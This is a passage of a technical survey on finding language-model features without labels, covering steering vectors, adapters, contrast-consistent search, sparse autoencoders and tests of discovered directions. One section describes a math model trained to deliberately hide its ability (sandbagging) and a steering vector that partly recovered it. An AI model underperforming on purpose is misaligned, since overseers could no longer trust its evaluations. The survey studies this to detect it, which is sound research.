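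Scores ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86, and five of the 20 sets matched their vectors well. Three of those five gave vectors that steered the model cleanly, one each towards asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. The model asked more questions as the strength of the follow-up vector rose, but at strength 7 it sometimes rambled without reaching a question mark. For empathy and preaching, Gemini compared unlabelled steered and unsteered answers. Above strength 4, Gemini rated the steered answers lower because the text had deteriorated so much.

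The other two vectors were less clear. One made the model mention more often that it was an AI. The other seemed to add a third character to the conversation, but subtracting the vector produced alliterative, poetic text. The experimenter suspects that it combines two separate directions, which is possible because nothing in a search for large changes keeps such directions apart.

One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but its extracted vector did not. The linearity score was still 0.80, well within the range for the whole experiment, so a vector can score that high without reproducing the most obvious part of a behaviour. The same judge described answers to the same prompts, so the descriptions would probably be somewhat similar whatever the vector did. Scoring each adapter set against another set's vector would show how much of the 0.80 comes from this similarity. The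 vectors also had a slight advantage because they were computed from averages that included the test prompts.

The rude adapters may have made different additions at different tokens, which an average would blur. A better way of extracting the vector might also have worked. Wang and colleagues noticed that their adapters sometimes added very long vectors on the first few tokens, so they used only the last 20 tokens of each passage. *Causal-Steer* also compares activations on identical inputs with and without an adapter, but it removes noise with principal components and replaces the mean with a geometric median, which outliers affect less. For example, the mean of 1, 1, 1 and 9 is 3, while the median is 1.

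### Adapters for an image generator

These objectives don't require the adapters to have different effects. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds this requirement when training adapters for image generators. Given a prompt such as "picture of a monster", it trains a set of adapters, called sliders, that each change the picture in a different way. Users can adjust the strength of each slider and combine several.

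These generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Different noise gives different pictures for the same prompt. Gandikota and colleagues generated about 5,000 samples and converted them to vectors with CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space according to their meaning. They then computed the principal components of these vectors, v₁, v₂ and so on, which are perpendicular to one another. Each component became the target for one adapter. If Δᵢ is the change that adapter i makes to a picture's CLIP vector, the loss is

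Σᵢ (1 − cos(Δᵢ, vᵢ)).

Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and both adapters move pictures along (1, 0). The loss is 0 for adapter 1 and 1 for adapter 2, so training pushes adapter 2 to move pictures towards (0, 1) instead. When Gandikota and colleagues trained several adapters on one concept without this objective, many of them were redundant or useless.

Mack and Turner's search makes steering vectors perpendicular at the source layer, but perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects. In Qwen-14B-Chat, the changes these vectors caused at the target layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, compared with nearly 0 for random directions. SliderSpace separates the effects directly.

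Gandikota and colleagues evaluated the method mostly on SDXL-DMD, a faster version of the image generator SDXL that tends to produce similar pictures for the same prompt. They turned on three randomly chosen sliders for each picture and asked people to compare grids of pictures. The percentages measure how often people preferred the SliderSpace grid.

| Subject | Compared with | More diverse | More useful |
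|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| Concepts | SDXL-DMD with help from a language model | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Concepts | SDXL | 65.3% | 61.2% |
| Art styles | Prompts naming real artists | 54% | 63% |
| Art styles | Prompts written by a language model | 73% | 67% |
| Art styles | Generic prompts | 87% | 88% |

They also used FID, which measures how different two collections of pictures are (lower is better). Across 30,000 everyday captions, a general set of 64 sliders improved SDXL-DMD's FID from 15.52 to 12.12, close to SDXL's 11.72. The pictures also matched their captions slightly better. For art styles, they compared pictures with a collection based on 4,388 artists whose styles users had found SDXL could imitate. Pictures made with ten sliders were as close to this collection as those made with 64 sliders that researchers had trained on styles chosen in advance.

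These results show that the sliders add useful variety, though some of it is expected because turning on random sliders is bound to make pictures differ more. In the hardest comparison in the table, against prompts naming real artists, people only slightly preferred SliderSpace for diversity.

The sliders also depend on which differences between images CLIP captures. The 5,000 samples are unlabelled, but CLIP was trained on captioned images, so human descriptions influence the sliders indirectly. When Gandikota and colleagues used the generator's own output space instead, the sliders mostly changed colour, texture and shape. With FaceNet, a network for recognising faces, they found sliders for age and other features of a person's appearance.

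### Revealing a behaviour or teaching it

The main objection to adapters is that they might add a new behaviour to the model instead of revealing one it already had. Adapters can store new information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested this with sequences of random tokens, which the model could not have learned beforehand, and with planted two-digit secrets. Fine-tuning on the secrets stored 92% of their information in the adapter. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model using rewards for its own attempts, stored none.

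What an adapter can learn depends on what the training signal contains. Gradient descent on input vectors can make even a randomly initialised network output a chosen fact, so producing that output is little evidence that the network already knew the fact. Mack and Turner's objective had no target output and contained no Portuguese, so the vocabulary and grammar of the Portuguese output must have come from Qwen's frozen weights.

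But an objective without a target can still create behaviour that the original model never shows. The adapter may have damaged Qwen's arithmetic, in which case the search created the strange formulas rather than uncovering an existing behaviour. One answer can therefore contain both behaviour the model already had and behaviour the adapter created.

SliderSpace is more likely to reveal existing variation when its principal components come from the same generator's pictures, since the generator already varies along them. In the experiments on concepts and art styles, however, Gandikota and colleagues used pictures from SDXL to train sliders for SDXL-DMD, a faster model, so the sliders might restore variety that SDXL-DMD had lost. Even so, each slider's target was only a direction in CLIP space, and a direction contains far too little information to teach a generator to draw in a new style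 from scratch.

A low rank is weak evidence that an adapter reveals an existing ability, although researchers sometimes rely on it. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) used worked solutions to teach adapters spatial reasoning. Cutting the adapters' rank from 16 to 1 left 676,416 trainable parameters, or 0.09% of the model, but the rank-one version still solved all 128 problems in one test and 196 to 199 of 200 in another. Training only on the final answers reduced accuracy, so the content of the training data mattered more than the rank.

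A rough calculation supports this. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can store 3.95 bits per parameter. A rank-one correction to one of GPT-3's square matrices has 24,576 parameters. If adapters store a similar amount per parameter, this correction could store about 97,000 bits, enough for about 138 random sequences of 64 tokens each.

Far smaller changes are better evidence that the model already had the ability. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) cites one experiment where training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered half of the performance gap, and another where reinforcement learning succeeded with only 13. At 3.95 bits each, 13 parameters hold about 51 bits, which can't contain much of a reasoning method. However, the 13-parameter experiment used a model that already had instruction training. On base models, reinforcement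 learning with randomly placed parameters failed entirely, so a failure with a tiny adapter doesn't show that the ability is missing.

*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a more direct measure than counting parameters, which is the smallest number of bits a trained adapter can be compressed to while the adapted model keeps its new behaviour. If a few hundred bits are enough for a complex behaviour, the frozen model must supply most of what that behaviour requires. A simple behaviour could still be new, since very few bits are needed to specify that a model should always answer "no".

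Short training is also some evidence that a model already had most of an ability, because it should then need less training to express it. But the number of steps is a poor measure by itself. The 20 sets of adapters went through their prompts only once, but with an unusually large learning rate of 0.1, so each step could change the weights a lot. The rank-one adapter for spatial reasoning reached its required accuracy after only 384 steps, but it had worked solutions to learn from. A researcher would learn more by recording how much the model has changed when the behaviour first appears.

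Held-out prompts can show whether an adapter has learned something general or only fitted its training data. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on inputs and outputs of a function such as 3x + 2, identified by a meaningless codename, and then asked the model to describe the function. With adapters in every layer at once, the model failed almost completely, but with a single adapter in an early layer it often succeeded. They think the single adapter was less likely to overfit. Gandikota and colleagues' sliders for "person" also worked on "athlete", and even on "dog". But a newly taught skill can also generalise, as it did with the spatial-reasoning adapters, so this test can't settle whether a behaviour was already in the model or came from training the adapter.

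A fixed vector can't carry out a new calculation by itself, so if a vector extracted from an adapter reproduces the behaviour, the model's own later layers must perform the calculation. Wang and colleagues extracted vectors from their function adapters by taking the first principal component of the added vectors and, separately, by averaging their directions. In early layers, the extracted vectors could match the adapters, but overall their results varied more and generalised less well.

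Even when a single vector can replace an adapter, it can both teach the model something new and reveal what it already knew. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the training data gave distances between known cities and a place called only "City 12345", and the model had to work out which city it was. They trained a vector that, when added at the codename, let the model name the city and answer other questions about it. Training taught the model which city the codename stood for, but the model already knew the facts about that city.

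## Other methods that replace labels with structure in the data

The searches for steering vectors and adapters use the size of an effect in place of labels. Other methods rely on a regularity that the researcher expects in the data, for example that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

| Method | What goes in | What replaces the labels | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Questions, each answered both "yes" and "no" | The two answers have opposite truth values | One yes-no classifier |
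| Principal components of repeated samples | 30 answers to one prompt | The largest differences between answers are ones people care about | Two directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large body of text | Each activation contains only a few features | Thousands of directions |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways | Few concepts change in each pair, in varied combinations | One direction for each changing concept |
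| Causal differentiating concepts | Prompts grouped by how the model responds | Changing one concept is enough to move between some groups | A few coordinates that predict the response |

### Statements and their negations

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false or people don't know the answer.

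The method takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version must be true and the other false, but the algorithm isn't told which. It saves the model's activation at the last token of each version. The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the final word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation.

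A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the version is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 if p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 if both are 0.5.

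The loss does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the one with the higher test accuracy, so their evaluation used a little label information. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could be used to identify the "true" answer without labels.

Across ten data sets and five models, CCS had an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. Such prompts lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they didn't mislead most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS can find the right answer when a model's output is false comes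 mainly from UnifiedQA.

### Other features that fit the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides truth would be consistent across negations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no property of the questions can also meet this condition. For example, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the outputs depend only on whether the word count is even.

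Their second theorem shows that for any trained probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their values on any chosen questions reverses the trained probe's answers to those questions. The first term of the loss doesn't change, because it depends only on (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². The second term doesn't change either, once it includes Farquhar and colleagues' correction to the original loss, which treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

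The theorems don't prove that a linear probe could compute these answers from real activations, or that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. In one, the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the last word. Principal components and k-means, a standard clustering method, also mostly separated the prompts by that word.

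In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, with the opinion again chosen at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The probes may not have tracked a belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

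In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question being tested. Its examples showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, but remained accurate on other topics.

Stricter logical rules may not solve the problem these experiments raise, because a simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge and so would also satisfy those rules. Burns had suggested that a model probably has only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

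### Removing the distraction

Both versions of a question end with the same word, so it is odd that "Banana" can mislead CCS. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) offers an explanation. Let a be 1 for the version that calls the review positive and −1 for the version that calls it negative, and let w be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose the model also represents the product aw. In a "Banana" pair, aw is 1 for the "positive" version and −1 for the "negative" one, and in a "Shed" pair these values are reversed. Since aw takes opposite values within every pair, as the loss requires, a probe that reads it will sort the reviews by word. Subtracting the average doesn't help, because aw averages to 0 over all the "positive" versions.

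To fix this, they first group similar pairs and then subtract the averages within each group. They group the pairs by the mean of each pair's two activations, in which truth should cancel out but the shared word remains. In the "Banana" group, aw is 1 for every "positive" version, so subtracting the group's average removes it. Whether a version is true still varies within the group, so the subtraction doesn't remove that information.

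On Mistral 7B with random words, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of principal components from 0.51 to 0.81. A supervised probe reached 0.94. With Alice's stated opinion, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but principal components barely changed. Laurito and colleagues found Alice's opinion less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had, and they couldn't reproduce the experiment about companies on any of three models.

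Grouping didn't solve the problem of simulated characters. With or without grouping, CCS was right 76% of the time on a set of common claims when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, compared with about 65% when the prompt didn't mention him.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* tests the two terms of the CCS loss separately. On five data sets where CCS worked well, probes trained with only the second term, which rewards confidence, had mean accuracies between 81% and 100%, compared with 60% to 70% for probes trained with only the first term, which expresses the logic of negation. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most. This is consistent with the view of Farquhar and colleagues that CCS finds whatever is most prominent, and it may explain why CCS and principal components gave such similar results in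 their experiments.

The paper replaces both terms with a problem that has an exact solution. If x⁺ and x⁻ are the centred activations for a pair, it looks for the unit vector n that makes

Σ (n·x⁺)(n·x⁻)

as negative as possible. Readings of 3 and −3 contribute −9, while 0.1 and −0.1 contribute only −0.01, and 3 and 3 contribute +9. Prominent features therefore still have an advantage, but the solution is a ranked list of perpendicular directions instead of a single probe. Each has a score, called an eigenvalue, and if one score stands out, the pairs probably isolate a single feature.

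In a data set of questions about everyday causes and effects, two directions had scores that stood out. The top one separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes. The ranking showed that something was wrong with the pairs, but it still took reading examples to learn what the first direction meant, and labels to learn that the second was useful.

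### Harder tests on newer models

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, principal components and several related methods on Llama 3.1. The first task was to recognise correct solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the size of the drop seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

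They also used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, except for ensembles that combined many principal components.

Without labels, researchers also can't balance the true and false examples. If every solution in the training data is correct, then every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting each version's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the final words. CCS did get much worse in this case. Training only on wrong solutions should cause the same problem, but CCS then did as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

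No method trained on data in which at least 99% of the examples were safe scored above 0.75 AUROC at detecting malicious computer commands. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter one. A few labels from an easy, unrelated task can therefore work better than unlabelled examples from the target task.

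A concept that isn't prominent may be impossible to find this way. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In a test designed to be impossible, the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, since nothing about the model's idea of a good poem favors mentioning the sun.

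The direction CCS finds may also stop working during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 100 CCS probes on Gemma 3 and kept the 70 that classified answers to new factual questions with at least 90% accuracy. After a long conversation in which the model played an unusual role, such as a spiritual guide who turns out to be a god, these probes often did worse than guessing, even on basic facts. Supervised probes remained fairly reliable on basic facts, but they also reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation.

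### Variation between a model's own answers

All these methods start from a chosen concept. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) also starts from one, gender, and extracts a vector for it using probability weights instead of labels. *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) chooses no concept in advance and examines how a model's answers to the same prompt differ.

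One method samples 30 answers to a single prompt, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It averages the second-to-last layer's activations over the tokens of each answer, then computes the first two principal components of the 30 averages. To name a component, the method steers the model in both directions along it and asks a Llama model for one word that describes the difference. When the prompt asked for a message celebrating a project launch, steering in one direction produced a message that began "Hey Team!", and steering in the other produced one that began "Greetings esteemed colleagues". The Llama model named this component "Formality".

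To see whether the axes matched what people wanted, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight people to list up to five style controls for each of 20 prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes matched a request (precision), and the two axes covered an average of 43.6% of each person's requests for a prompt (recall). In a separate test, raters judged that the steered texts fit the axis's name mostly or very well in 75.6% of their ratings.

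People made 3.9 requests per prompt on average, so Mallavarapu and Gu calculate that two axes could cover at most about 51.7% of them. This limit assumes that each axis matches only one request, but some axes probably counted as matching several similar requests, because otherwise a precision of 72.8% would allow a recall of only about 38%. The matching was also fairly loose, since a text-embedding model had to give an axis's name and a request a similarity of only 0.65. In one run, 62.5% of axes passed this test, but only 25% exactly matched a requested name.

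A comparison with the text of the answers alone gives better evidence that the activations matter. Principal components of ordinary text embeddings reached a precision of 38.4% and mostly reflected length and vocabulary. But activations from DeepSeek-7B-Chat, another of the four models, did no better, at 35.3%. Their largest components mainly reflected structure and formatting, and Mallavarapu and Gu suspect that the model's training made formatting unusually dominant. The smaller components, which they did not examine, might still reflect style.

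Sampling can reveal only differences that already appear among the 30 answers, while Mack and Turner's search can push a model into behaviour it would almost never show by chance. In preliminary tests by Mallavarapu and Gu, the sampled axes also made weaker steering vectors than contrast pairs did. This is unsurprising, since principal components measure how much activations vary, not how strongly later layers respond.

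### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions across a large body of text instead of a single prompt. In its basic form it computes

f = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ), and then ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Here h is an activation, and f is a much longer list of numbers, most of which should be zero. Each column of W_d is a direction of length 1, and the corresponding entry of f determines how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average of

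‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes each active entry, so training pushes the network to represent an activation with as few directions as possible. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, published SAEs have about 32,000 or 128,000 entries. To learn what an entry means, researchers usually give a language model examples of text that activate that entry.

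This loss explains Mack and Turner's point that an SAE is unlikely to learn features its training text never activates. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and occurs in one token in a thousand. Leaving it out adds 1 to the squared error on those tokens, or 0.001 on average. Leaving out a feature with strength 5 that occurs in one token in a million adds 25 on those tokens, but only 0.000025 on average. If the SAE has room for only one of them, learning the common feature reduces the average error 40 times as much, ignoring the sparsity penalty. If a feature never occurs, an entry for it doesn't reduce the error at all. During training, an entry's direction changes only in response to inputs that activate it, so no input would move it towards the missing feature.

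When such a feature appears later, the SAE either represents it with a combination of other dictionary entries or leaves it in the reconstruction error. Training the SAE on text that contains the feature might solve this, but a larger dictionary doesn't.

An SAE can also misrepresent features that do occur in the training text. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions always appear together, each with strength 1. Two separate entries reconstruct them perfectly with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single entry halfway between them, with strength √2, also reconstructs them perfectly, but its penalty is only about 1.41λ, so training favors the single entry. An SAE could also split one concept into several. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, give the example of "Einstein" being split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These entries are easy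 to understand, but they make it harder to change only the model's representation of Einstein.

### Learning from differences between texts

A method is identifiable if, given enough data, it recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and scale. Ordinary SAEs are not guaranteed to do this without extra assumptions. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) obtains a guarantee by applying the autoencoder to differences between activations.

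The method starts from pairs of texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text can be described with five concepts, of which only opinion, colour and texture differ between the two. Nobody has to label which concepts differ. The autoencoder receives the difference between the two texts' final-layer activations and is trained to reconstruct it from as few concept changes as possible.

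The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
2. The concepts that change have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the activation has entries.
3. The changes in the data are varied enough to span every combination of those concepts.
4. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must between them include changes to every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

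Under the first three assumptions, an autoencoder that reconstructs every difference perfectly finds the right space of concepts but may mix them together. The fourth, sparsity, separates them. Suppose colour and texture change by (2, 0) in one pair, (0, 3) in a second and (1, −2) in a third. These changes contain four non-zero numbers in total. If the autoencoder used the sum and difference of colour and texture instead, it would get (2, 2), (3, −3) and (−1, 3), which contain six. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under all four assumptions, any mixture would need more non-zero numbers on average, so the best solution contains one direction per concept, which can serve as a steering vector.

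If colour and texture always changed together, sparsity couldn't tell them apart. The fourth assumption excludes this case, but it doesn't require any concept to change alone. With three concepts, every pair of examples could differ in two of them, as long as all three combinations of two concepts occur.

The guarantee also requires the correct limit on the average number of changes per pair, which a researcher wouldn't normally know. In practice, Joshi and colleagues replace the count of non-zero numbers with the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimise but isn't covered by the proof. They report that the method does better than ordinary SAEs in many settings. Like SAEs, the method can't find a concept that never varies in its data. Its advantage is that a researcher who suspects a certain kind of difference can collect pairs that contain it without labelling each one.

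### Concepts that change the model's response

Sparse shift autoencoders find concepts that differ between texts, whether or not those concepts affect the model's behaviour. Goyal and colleagues' method searches only for concepts that explain a chosen behaviour.

In the main example, a model reads a short biography and estimates whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For occupations in between, it answers yes more often for men than for women. This gives four groups of prompts, which a researcher can form by clustering the model's probabilities of answering yes, without specifying gender or occupation as the reason for the differences.

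The method compresses the final-layer activation into a few numbers, here two, and is trained to predict the group from them. It assumes that the log-odds between groups depend linearly on the true concepts, which is enough to recover the concepts up to a linear mixture and a shift. To separate the concepts, Goyal and colleagues also assume that each concept has two groups between which an example can move when only that concept changes. Changing gender moves someone between the two middle groups, and changing occupation moves them from the high group to a middle one. During training, the method therefore searches for pairs of examples from different groups whose compressed activations differ in only one number. Under both assumptions, the numbers it learns match the true concepts except for order and scale.

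Goyal and colleagues tested this with real biographies and activations from Llama-3.1-8B. One measure, disentanglement, is 1 if each learned number reflects only one concept. A baseline scored 0.05 when trained both to reconstruct its input and to predict the group, although its two numbers together contained most of the information about gender and occupation. Their method, which predicts the group and uses the second assumption, scored 0.86, higher than any SAE they tried.

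However, Goyal and colleagues formed the four groups in this test from simulated responses, not Llama's own answers. They based the simulated responses on each person's known gender and occupation so that their assumptions would hold. The result shows that the method can separate two concepts in real activations when exactly those two determine the groups. A real model's salary estimates might also depend on age, nationality or writing style, and the two numbers would then have to combine several causes. Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to real refusals, where the two numbers seemed to represent harmfulness and topic, but they had no known concepts to check this against.

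## Selecting, naming and testing the directions found

A search without labels produces a list of vectors, often 512 for a DCT. To claim that one of them corresponds to a feature, a researcher has to select it, which often requires labels, then describe what it does and check the description on new text.

### Choosing among hundreds of vectors

One experiment used a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that other researchers had trained to hide most of its mathematical ability. The experimenter fitted a DCT to eight maths questions and obtained 512 vectors. They then steered the model with each vector on 32 more questions and kept the vector that scored best. On 100 new questions, that vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%.

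Fitting the DCT required no answers, but choosing the vector required 32, and someone had to decide beforehand to look for mathematical ability. This is still a light use of labels, because picking one of 512 vectors uses only 9 bits of information (2⁹ = 512), whereas training a probe adjusts thousands of weights to fit the labels.

The best score among many vectors is usually higher than that vector's true accuracy. Suppose that all 512 vectors are useless and that every answer has an independent 3% chance of being right. Any one vector then has about a 0.25% chance of getting at least 5 of the 32 questions right, but the chance that at least one of the 512 will is about 72%. That vector would seem to have raised accuracy from 3% to about 16%, but its expected accuracy on new questions would still be 3%.

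If a researcher scores m vectors on n questions, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy on average by at most

√(ln m / 2n).

This comes to 31 percentage points for 512 vectors and 32 questions, and 18 points for 512 vectors and 100 questions. With 32 questions, doubling the vectors to 1,024 raises it only from 31 to 33 points, so adding questions helps much more than cutting candidates. Trying several layers or several values of R also adds candidates. The best arithmetic vector in Power Steering was chosen from 378 layer pairs, so its results on separate problems are better evidence than its 90% on the original test.

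The 23% avoids this kind of inflation because it was measured on 100 new questions, though it still has an ordinary sampling error of about 8 points either way. If a researcher looks at the test result and then tries another vector, the new result on those same questions can be inflated.

When nobody has a behaviour in mind, there is no score for ranking the vectors, so someone has to read the outputs. Choosing a vector this way is also a form of selection, and the strangest of 512 answers may be a fluke of random sampling. Generating several more answers with the same vector before naming it helps check for this.

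### From an output to a name

A name is useful if researchers can use it to predict what a vector will do on new prompts. "Minecraft" and "video games" both fit the steered model's advice about finding diamonds with a pickaxe. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask the steered model how to get more coins. Minecraft's villagers trade in emeralds, but many other games use coins, so the two names imply different answers.

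One of Mack and Turner's own questions gives some evidence of this kind. When asked whether there was a diamond in the box, the steered model never mentioned Minecraft, but it talked about "the game world" and suggested a "/give" command, which Minecraft has. However, its advice on cats included mounting and riding one, which players can't do, so the name predicts the setting of the model's answers better than their accuracy about the game.

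A language model can suggest names too, as in the study of repeated samples, but any name will tend to fit the outputs it was based on. A blind test avoids this problem. The researcher gives the name to someone who has never seen the vector's outputs, shows them steered and unsteered answers to 20 new prompts, and asks which answer in each pair is steered. Someone who guesses has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. Using answers from a similar vector instead of unsteered ones makes the test stricter. For example, if the judge can't tell the Minecraft vector's answers from the role-playing vector's, the test shows only that both vectors are about games.

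A researcher can also find ordinary text that activates the direction by computing v·h across a large collection of text and reading the passages with the highest values. If the top passages for the Minecraft vector are about Minecraft, they support the name with evidence that doesn't depend on steering. If they have nothing to do with games, the vector may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

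### What each test rules out

A random vector of the same length shows how much of the change comes from the size of the perturbation alone. The best of 512 learned vectors should be compared with the best of 512 random ones. The kind of random vector also matters, because in informal experiments on GPT-2, random directions with the same covariance as real activations affected the output much more than uniformly random directions did. A learned vector that has a larger effect than only the uniformly random ones might just point in a direction along which activations vary a lot.

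Testing the vector on unseen prompts shows whether it has a general effect or merely produced an odd continuation of its training prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that a vector's effect varies between inputs, so averages can be misleading. If a vector raises a formality score by 3 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 30%, the average rise of 1.5 hides the prompts on which it backfires. The test should also include prompts on which the vector's name gives no reason to expect a change.

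Testing a vector at several strengths helps to rule out an effect that appears only at one lucky setting. If the vector represents something that comes in degrees, such as how many questions the model asks, a stronger push should produce more of it, up to a point. A change of subject may instead happen suddenly, as the activation crosses from one stable region to another, so a jump doesn't disprove the vector's name. In the experiment with 20 sets of adapters, all the extracted vectors tested had the same useful range of strengths, beyond which the model wrote gibberish. This suggests that the breakdown depends mainly on the size of the push and reveals little about any one vector's meaning.

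Subtracting a vector can show that it mixes two directions, as it did with the vector for a third character. That vector may combine a small amount of a "character" direction c with a large negative amount of an "alliteration" direction a. If v = 0.2c − 0.98a, adding 4v pushes the model 0.8 towards the extra character and 3.9 away from alliteration, but ordinary answers contain hardly any alliteration, so a reader notices only the character. Subtracting 4v pushes the model 3.9 towards alliteration, which is much easier to notice.

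When subtracting a vector has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because some features, unlike "formal", have no opposite. Subtracting an "about Minecraft" vector while the model answers a question about tax should have little effect even if the vector's name is correct.

Adding a vector shows only that it can cause a behaviour. Erasing its direction, as Elazar and colleagues did with probe directions, tests whether the model needs it:

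h' = h − (v·h)v, where v has length 1.

For code, this would mean removing the direction v from an unsteered model and checking whether it can still write a program. If it can't, and removing a random direction has no effect, that is good evidence that the model depends on something along v. If it still can, the model may not use v, or other directions may carry the same information.

Removing a direction can also create artificial activations. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model normally uses only the first, so a typical activation is (4, 0). Removing the direction (1, 0) gives (0, 0), as intended. But if the search returned the mixture (0.71, −0.71), removing it gives (2, 2). This leaves half of the useful number and gives the unused one a value it would never normally have.

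### More than 800 vectors for code

More than one vector can pass several of these tests. The clearest example is the set of more than 800 vectors that make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. The researchers trained each one at layer 8, using gradient descent, to reproduce the average layer-16 activation that the original code vector, v₀, had produced on one prompt. After every update, they removed any component of the new vector along v₀ or a vector found earlier.

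Activations in this model have 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually perpendicular. The algorithm found 1,558 before the rest shrank towards zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python. The 893rd produced what looked like JavaScript. The vectors became less reliable towards the end of the 800s, and most after about the 1,032nd no longer produced code.

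The researchers also measured how far each new vector's next-word probabilities were from those under v₀. The difference stayed close to zero until about the 700th vector. By this measure, far fewer vectors closely matched the alien-species vector or one that made the model write science and maths problems. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found roughly 800 meaningful vectors for each of these behaviours too. The measurement covered only the last token of one prompt, so it missed answers that expressed the same behaviour in different words.

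This correction weakens the theory that the model represents common features redundantly. A model has to combine "code" with many other features, so having several code directions might help it avoid interference. The theory predicts many more vectors for code than for alien species, but the counts were similar.

A second correction concerns the average of the first 20 code vectors, which had not produced code, probably because it was too short. When the researchers multiplied averages of n vectors by √n to restore the original length of about 20, the model wrote code again.

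### Many features, or many ways to reach one

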